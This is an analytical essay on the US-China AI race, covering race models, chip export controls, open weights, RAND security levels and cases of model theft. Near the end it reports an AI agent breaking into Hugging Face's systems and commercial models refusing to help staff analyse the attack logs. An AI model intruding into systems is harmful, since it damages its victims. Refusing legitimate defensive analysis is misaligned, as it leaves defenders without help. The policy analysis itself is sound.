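Katzke and Futerman discuss only extreme security of the kind Aschenbrenner proposes. They add that such measures would put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy. Moderate security might keep China from taking every model without leaving it to guess at the purpose of a sealed project. A lab could protect itself well enough to defeat criminals, terrorists and most governments, and to make theft slow and uncertain even for China, while leaving its general progress visible.

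This middle course depends on gradual progress. Moderate security lowers the chance of theft in any given year, which helps a good deal if each model is only somewhat better than the one before. But a successful theft delivers the whole model, so if one particular model would decide the balance of power, a single theft would be a disaster. From Beijing's point of view, so would a single failure to steal it, and both halves of the trap would remain. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual improvement would probably let other states keep up and so would not produce a decisive advantage. The trap is therefore a serious objection against people who expect a sudden leap, but a weaker one against people who want ordinary protection for valuable software.

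### Why frightened states might still hold back

A state that fears both losing the race and losing control of the winning system has to compare the two risks. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of a failure that threatens human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back, which it considers just as bad as that failure. The US therefore builds the system and accepts the risk to everyone, because it fears China more. If it thought the chance of China going ahead was only 5 percent, it would wait for the same reason.

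The authors conclude that the two countries face what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so with these numbers a government needs only slight confidence in its rival to justify it.

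The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. That low value reflects Katzke and Futerman's view that even the winner would face war, loss of control, or the end of its own democracy at the hands of whoever ran the machine. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leads to an outcome that both dislike. Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree with the critics largely about how good it would be to win. They rate an American victory much higher than Katzke and Futerman do because they expect the winner to have time to make its systems safe.

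### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a lead in the race and hostility between teams each affect safety. The model uses three quantities to describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI.
- **Safety** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if that team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
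- **Enmity** measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, and a lead of 0.5 is half that gain.

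Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just under s − L. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − L, so overtaking is worth s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team values that success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).

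The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − L is no greater than s(1 − e), which is true when s is at most L/e. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting precautions and passing it. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose enmity is 1 and a theft cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.1, and that enmity then falls while the lead stays at 0.1.

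| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After the theft | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Enmity falls by half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity falls to a fifth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Supporters of denial focus on the fraction's numerator. Aschenbrenner's claim that theft would force the US to skip precautions describes the fall from the first row to the second. Critics focus on the denominator, and the last row shows that a large enough fall in hostility undoes all the damage from the theft. Both sides are right about the direction of the effect they describe.

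A policy that changes both numbers is harder to judge. Suppose strict controls raise the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader's safety falls from 0.67 to 0.56, even though the controls increased the lead as intended. Denial makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If controls doubled the lead and raised enmity by a tenth, they would be well worth having.

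Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, so their model cannot show whether denial raises it. Support for that claim has to come from history or from evidence about China. No one knows how many skipped precautions the American lead is worth, or how to quantify how much Beijing would mind an American success. As they note, the model also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, knows how risky its choices are, and settles at once on its final level of safety, without reacting step by step. The only disaster in the model is an AI that goes wrong. The model leaves out war, sabotage and a victor who abuses its power. A fuller model would not treat a lead as safe if it prompted a preventive attack.

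Each additional team also increases the danger, both when the teams know each other's capabilities and when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This gives supporters of denial another argument, because controls that kept some developers out of the race would reduce the number of teams. The paper itself suggests encouraging teams to merge.

### Whether rivals should know how they stand

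Armstrong and colleagues found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Two teams at enmity 1, for example, might have capabilities that differ by up to twice the gain from dropping all precautions. The paper's formulas then give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both know everything. A team that sees its rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing cannot respond to a close race, and in this example they gain so little by cutting corners that they take full care.

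The finding has exceptions. If enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. But in all the cases examined, teams are safest when they don't know any team's strength, including their own.

Each of the leading AI labs has a fair idea of where it stands, because the labs release models every few months and independent testers rank them soon afterwards. Secrecy about unreleased models could leave the labs a little more ignorant of their position, which is a point in Aschenbrenner's favour. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust an agreement would need.

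Ignorance also creates a risk that the model does not cover. Rendall and colleagues warn that if two states cannot judge each other's AI, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one may not know that the other has already broken into its systems. Having less information could therefore make generals less careful, even if it also made developers more careful. Whether secrecy is good on balance depends on which mistake is more likely: a lab rushing because it sees a competitor close behind, or a government misjudging an enemy's strength.

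### Talk of a race

Critics also say that politicians and companies help create the race by describing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, makes this argument in the 2026 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues say that some of these people believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit when the government supports them and leaves them unregulated.

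The belief that China is racing to build advanced AI could become self-fulfilling. American officials hear that China is racing, so they loosen regulation at home and promise to win. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese officials read such statements and conclude that the United States means to dominate them. They then pursue advanced AI with more money and urgency, and Americans cite this effort as proof that the race was real all along. Rendall and colleagues think China is not clearly racing to superintelligence today but may feel compelled to if that belief becomes widespread.

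They argue this partly because China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. They also point out that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and control that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed it was in a race for survival.

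However, public statements are poor evidence about a secretive government, and they can change. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also disputes only that China is racing for superintelligence. China could have no such plan and still compete hard over chips, robots and weapons, as its own policy documents say it does. And if the story of a race is self-fulfilling, it becomes more true each year. Showing in 2026 that Americans invented the race would therefore not establish that China would stop if Americans stopped talking about it.

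Rendall and colleagues think a race would carry a "triple risk". Two of the risks are familiar from earlier arms races. The United States might lose, or the race might cause a war, because it would speed up automated warfare and make both sides fear a sudden shift in power. The new risk is that people might lose control of the AI systems themselves, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder.

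They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to spend an American lead on safety. He assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, and that Washington would then use its position to make AI safe. They answer that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. In the race model, a lead only gives the leader time to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues assume the leader will use that time because the teams in their model understand the danger and want to avoid it, but a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would not use it that way.

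### What China was doing before the controls

The main answer to this argument is that China wanted military AI before Washington tried to deny it the means to build it. China's national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kot shows that the plan also called for AI to produce leaps in military capability and made military-civil fusion one of its core missions. The plan came out two years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei and five years before the chip controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot have caused it.

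The critics can reply that the spiral started earlier. Around 2014 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of using new technology to offset growing Chinese and Russian military strength, and Beijing had been studying the American defence industry as a threat since the 1990s. On this view, the 2017 plan was itself a response. An American official could trace the spiral back to China's show of force near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and a Chinese official could go back further. The theory of the security dilemma predicts this kind of dispute, because each side remembers its own moves as precautions.

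The dates rule out the claim that China had no interest in military AI until American controls provoked it, and they make it unlikely that lifting the controls would end that interest. The controls could still have made China spend more, move faster, or accept weapons it would otherwise have tested for longer. To show that, critics would need evidence that Chinese military programmes sped up after 2022 by more than they would have without the controls.

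## The case for selling and publishing instead

People who consider China dangerous can still oppose denying it chips and model weights because they think denial is the wrong tool. Chip companies and some American officials argue that selling to China gives the United States more power over it than refusing to sell. Advocates of open-weight models argue that keeping weights secret holds back the wrong people. Some lawyers add that chip controls break world trade rules.

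### Keeping a rival as a customer

The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. His argument rests on the difficulty of changing chips. Many AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools for its own chips. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its software, which takes more work the more software it has written. On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), Huang said that half the world's AI developers were in China. He wanted them to build on American chips and software, which would then become a global standard, like the dollar.

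A ban pushes Chinese companies that would have chosen Nvidia towards Huawei. Huawei gains money for research, customers who find its faults, and developers who write for its chips, and can then compete with Nvidia abroad. Huang called this "a protected home market" in his statement to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, quoted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. He warned against repeating what happened in 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. He has also pointed out that when China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, American companies hurried to find other sources.

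Sales also pay for research. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have cut into the research budgets of chip designers and of the companies that make chipmaking machines, with effects that will last a decade. This argument is less convincing for Nvidia while chips are scarce. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that every American AI company was short of computing power. Nvidia can probably sell those companies much of what it does not sell to China.

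The most vocal supporters of the trade argument would profit from the sales. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that controls on an earlier chip cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock. AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, makes the same argument and had its own licences to sell to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The US government also had a financial stake, having arranged in August 2025 to take 15 percent of both companies' revenue from high-end chip sales to China.

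Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, doesn't sell chips, but he too has come to doubt the export controls, which he supported in 2022. He thinks they are hard to enforce and that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use.

### What the customer can do about it

Huang makes his case in public, so the Chinese government can see what he is proposing. It can let its companies buy American chips for as long as they need them while it pays for a domestic industry to replace those chips. Amodei, like Bresnick, expects China to develop its own chips either way. He wrote in January that selling to China in the meantime gives it "a big boost", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

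Dependence on American chips also gives Washington little immediate leverage. A chip keeps running after its maker stops selling to the owner, so a country that has stocked up would feel a ban only as its chips wore out or fell behind newer ones. McGuire put the lag at a few years, too long to influence a crisis over Taiwan that might last weeks. Renting out chips in American data centres would give Washington quicker control, because the data centre operator could cut off a customer's access. But the operator would first have to know who the customer was, and Mallaby pointed out that Chinese developers can rent through front companies.

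The United States tried a limited version of Huang's policy in 2026. In January it began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Chinese government then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

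An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equalled roughly a fifth of all China's AI computing power, by ChinaTalk's very uncertain estimate. Beijing was willing to go without them, at least for a time, to protect its own chipmakers. Huang can answer that Beijing learned to do so from four years of American bans, and nobody can know what it would have done if sales had never stopped. By 2026, however, China's government was itself protecting Huawei's home market, and American permission to sell could not change that.

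The trade argument also requires Nvidia to sell good chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that Huang told reporters in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded ones. Any chip good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's would also add substantially to what China can do. McGuire thought H200 sales might provide as much computing power in a year as China's own factories.

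### Huang's claim about China's army

When Zakaria asked whether these sales would help the PLA, Huang said, "We don't have to worry about that." He argued that an army would not build its systems on a rival's technology, because the rival could cut off the supply at any time, and that China already had enough computers of its own to build its armed forces.

The first reason has some force for equipment that needs spare parts for decades, but much less for training a model. Once training ends, the weights no longer depend on the chips that produced them, so an army could train a model on Nvidia's chips and later run it on Huawei's. Huang's reasoning also undermines his case for dependence. If the risk of a cut-off keeps the PLA away from American chips, it should also make the Chinese government wary of letting its leading companies rely on them, as it did in 2026.

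Evidence that PLA buyers have sought American chips also counts against Huang. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that he had lied about the military risk and that Nvidia had sold chips to Chinese military companies, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. This was an opponent's accusation, not a committee finding. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) noted that Huang's old certainty was missing during nearly 12 hours of questions from House members that week. He told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported. He still wants to sell to China, within limits the government sets for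 national security.

### What happened when the West denied technology to the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies kept export controls in place for much longer during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated them through a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods that members would not sell to communist countries without the others' consent.

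Historians disagree about what the Cold War export controls achieved, partly because they judge them against different aims. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) found that the broad embargo of the early years did little to weaken the Soviet Union militarily, because Moscow could move its best engineers and materials into weapons and leave civilians with the shortages. He also argued that the embargo helped Stalin tie Eastern Europe's economies to his own. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) judges a narrower policy more favorably. It found that the allies could sustain controls on goods of clear military value, but resisted when Washington tried to damage the Soviet economy as a whole. The controls also weakened when Washington set a poor example, as it did in the 1970s by requesting more exceptions for its own exporters than any of its allies did.

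Computer chips are the closest parallel. Soviet spies and engineers obtained American chips and copied them one by one. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) cites a 1985 CIA study that found the copies were consistently about five years behind. By the time a Soviet factory could make a chip reliably, American companies were selling a better one. Miller blames the copying strategy itself, along with political interference and too few civilian customers, and gives export controls only part of the credit, so the lag does not show how much CoCom achieved.

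The comparison with China helps both sides of the argument. Soviet factories could not choose freely between American and domestic chips, so American chipmakers lost few customers when sales were blocked. Chinese companies did have that choice, which makes Huang's warning about a protected market more serious for China than it would have been for the Soviet Union. Supporters of controls can reply that supply is easier to restrict now. According to McGuire, five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, while many countries could supply ordinary machine tools in the 1950s.

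CoCom has less to teach about model weights, because it controlled mainly physical goods that a buyer had to ship, install and repair.

### Whether trade law allows the controls

*Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that overly strict chip controls may violate the obligations of World Trade Organization (WTO) members. GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids export bans. China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022.

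The United States relies on Article XXI(b), which lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The article limits this to three situations: trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment, and action in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Liu and Lee favour a restrained reading and conclude that AI models and chips with commercial uses, or with both civilian and military uses, do not meet these conditions. Under a broader reading, a government could call almost any product a security matter, since armies also use lorries, boots and telephones.

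Washington can rely on the word "indirectly" in its defence. If military-civil fusion passes chips from companies to the PLA, a sale to a company may indirectly supply an army. That defence works better for blocking a sale to a military contractor than for a rule covering every buyer in China. The United States also maintains that each government judges its own security interests. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, but a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which no longer functions because Washington blocked the appointment of new judges.

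China would therefore probably not get any chips by winning. A win could still matter to the Netherlands and Japan, whose cooperation the controls depend on and whose governments rely more on trade rules. The restrained reading would also constrain Beijing, which has responded to the American controls by limiting its own exports of critical minerals.

### Whom withholding delays

The argument for publishing weights starts from a practical question: who has to wait when a lab keeps a model to itself? Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns it into a mathematical model. A lab has built an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Three groups want it:

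- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent.
- **Opportunistic adversaries** have little money or skill and will misuse a model only if it is easy to get.
- **Distributed defenders** are the many people and organisations that repair and protect software.

The lab can keep control of the model, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards but some opportunists will not.

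If the lab withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one is constant over time and doesn't depend on the other group's search, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Because publication would give everyone the model at once, this probability is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds for that group at time t.

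Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to every group, these rates give the following positions after one year.

| | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of usefulness that publication adds |
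|---|---|---|---|
| **Sophisticated adversaries** | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| **Distributed defenders** | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| **Opportunistic adversaries** | Very long | Near 0 | Near 1 |

In the first two rows, defenders gain more from publication than the adversaries the lab most fears, which favours publishing. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that publication gives opportunists nearly everything. Different rates of finding substitutes can reverse the first result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication would add 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

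Commey then adds the harm that each group could do or prevent, the wider benefits of access, and the harm from being unable to recall published weights. With his illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and permanent control is well behind. Across 2,048 combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards came first in 44 percent and permanent control in 18 percent. But the share for permanent control ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely he let the values vary. No one has measured most of these values, so the percentages are not the probability that each policy is best.

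An incident in July 2026 shows how withholding can hamper defenders. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Commey notes that one incident cannot show how often this happens.

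For a state like China, the most relevant version of the model is the one in which the adversary already has an adequate substitute. Withholding then does not weaken the adversary and may deprive defenders of a tool. This applies to the many military tasks that Chinese AI models can already do, but not to a task that only the newest American AI model can do.

An army can also download published weights as easily as a hospital can, and an American company can hardly enforce a ban on military use inside China. The army may even get more out of them. The makers of Kimi K3 recommend at least 64 AI chips to run it, which a government can find more easily than a small hospital can. Commey's argument is also stronger for cyberattacks than for robot soldiers, because the defenders in it work mostly by finding and repairing faults in software. Thousands of volunteers with a good model can make a country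 harder to hack, but they cannot do much about an armed drone.

Companies also have money at stake in this dispute. A lab that keeps its weights secret can charge for access. Meta, which published the Llama models, has acknowledged that it benefits when others build on them. Huang also campaigns for open models, and the people who download them need chips to run them. Commey concludes that a lab's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society. A sound decision would need an estimate of how long a capable state takes to get an equivalent model by any route, including theft, and he lists that among the things nobody has measured.

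## How a model can be stolen or copied

A state that wants the abilities of a guarded American model can try to copy its weights, learn the methods that produced it, or distil it by training another model on its answers. Copying the weights gives the thief the whole model but requires a break-in or a corrupt insider. Employees can pass on methods from memory. Distillation requires only accounts with the American company, although the copy is usually weaker than the original. There is far more public evidence of distillation than of stolen weights, partly because AI companies can find distillation in their own records of customers' requests.

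### What RAND's five levels mean

Labs and officials describe the security of model weights on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to attack a lab, grouped into nine classes, and finds that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere.

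Several classes of attack involve hacking, such as exploiting a software fault, using someone else's password, or finding a copy of the file that the lab guards less well. In others, a spy can bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with equipment before the lab receives it, or break into the building. The researchers also counted distillation as an attack. Strong defenses against one class don't make up for weak defenses against another, since even flawless software won't stop an engineer who has taken a bribe.

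The researchers then sorted attackers into five categories by their skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each one.

| Level | Attackers that a lab at this level can probably withstand | Upper limit of such an attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | $10,000 |
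| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | $1 million |
| **SL4** | Most routine operations by leading state agencies, of the kind that top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year | $10 million |
| **SL5** | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | $1 billion |

At SL3 a lab must assume that an intruder may already be inside. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that answers requests without letting anyone copy the file. It also needs two independent layers of defence, so that a single unknown fault cannot let a thief in. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. From SL4 upwards the lab builds its most important protections into hardware, because state agencies may know of many software faults that nobody else has found. At SL5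 it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that companies would probably need help from government security agencies to reach it.

The size of a model's file helps the people defending it. DeepSeek's 671-gigabyte model would take about an hour and a half to copy over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. If the lab limited that connection to a megabit per second, the copy would take 62 days, giving the security team two months to notice. A chatbot's answers are so short that such a limit might not inconvenience customers. Some of the specialists thought this measure would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, but others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

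They disagreed more about the higher levels. Nearly all accepted the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state agencies. An SL4 or SL5 rating therefore depends much more on the rater's judgment than an SL2 rating does.

AI has also begun to make categories of attacker harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who had each used AI to attack many victims. According to the report, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If a small gang can now do what only a state agency could do in 2024, a lab built to withstand gangs is less safe than its rating suggests. Defenders have the same tools, so the change need not favour thieves in the long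 run.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what it would take to stop China (Free Press Journal, 2026).

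Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August risk report, which ai.rud.is describes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company designs its protection of weights to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies, but does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software faults. It added that no other leading developer could stop them either. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so this description fits a rating at or slightly below that level. Anthropic listed ten protective measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but blacked out the caveats on six.

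The risk report covers events only up to 15 July 2026, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so it leaves out the autumn's security work. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

A rating below SL4 means a determined Chinese operation would have a good chance of success, though not that one has taken place. The Israeli news site Ynet pointed out that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

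The most tempting targets are models that nobody outside the labs can use. Anthropic has one called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, and Model 2 is a step towards such a model. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the encryption now in use. A spy who stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat the discovery.

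### Six weeks for better security

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the weights better and to work on alignment. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

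Anthropic used the delay to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems and has begun to replace outside software with its own. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to security, alignment and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Many came from the teams that make the models more capable, so the effects on that work will continue after training begins. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

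A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay would be justified if the added security lowered the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. The necessary reduction is smaller if the new defences also protect later models, as restricted clusters should, and larger if a thief short of chips could use only part of what was stolen. One such delay a year would slow a lab by about 12 percent, close to the slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept when he preferred a secure programme at 90 percent of full speed.

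Outsiders can check very little of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start, and that the company released new products on schedule throughout the autumn. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors in that filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

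That warning helps explain why labs underinvest in security. A lab that slows down to guard its weights falls behind its American rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", The Free Press Journal reported. Requiring every lab to do more would remove most of the disadvantage against American rivals, though the labs would still lose time against China.

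RAND's researchers expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and thought parts of SL5 could take years to put in place. To reach these levels, a lab would have to change how it builds data centres and accept that engineers could not always connect the equipment they needed to repair an urgent fault. It would have to do this while millions of customers used the same models over the internet.

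### What thieves are known to have taken

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the news reports of December 2026 add none. But weights have leaked without a break-in, after companies shared them with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked a model that the customer had received for early testing.

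The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of the best state attacks they know about, and most hacking groups of this kind stay hidden for years. Companies may also keep breaches quiet. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details of its technology, though not its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private person with no link to a foreign government.

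A Chinese lab that released a stolen model under its own name might still be found out later, because models have recognisable patterns and errors in their output. An army or intelligence agency that used the model on a closed network would be much less likely to be caught, so evidence would be scarcest for the military thefts that this fear is about.

Outsiders have sometimes gained access to a restricted model without getting its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a fault in a data-collection platform to obtain a digital key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then restricting to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access and found that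 they had not reached the weights.

### The Ding case and other stolen secrets

The clearest proven theft involved designs for AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

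While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Google discovered the copying only after Ding resigned at the end of 2023, when it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

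The files Ding took did not include any model weights. They would have helped a developer get more out of its chips, which is valuable in a country that is short of them, but they would not have supplied a working model. Prosecutors did not have to show that either company had built anything with the material, and the verdict does not establish that China's AI industry gained from it. The case does show that an employee with ordinary access could copy secrets from one of the world's most experienced technology companies for a long time.

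Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that advises the government on AI risks, made broader allegations in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). After speaking to officials and data centre operators, Gladstone reported learning of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. A former OpenAI researcher also told Gladstone that staff had reported security weaknesses internally and that the company had left them unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Gladstone did not name the company that was attacked or specify what the intruders took, so outsiders cannot check the account or tell whether model weights were stolen. The report recommended a much more secure national programme, and its allegations support that recommendation.

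### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The losses on record fit what RAND's researchers expected. The researchers concentrated on weights partly because weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, the design of its layers and the connections between them. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. Its architecture can be described in far less data, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. Limiting the copying speed so that DeepSeek's weights took 62 days to copy might protect them, but a 20-page description of the architecture would still get through in seconds.

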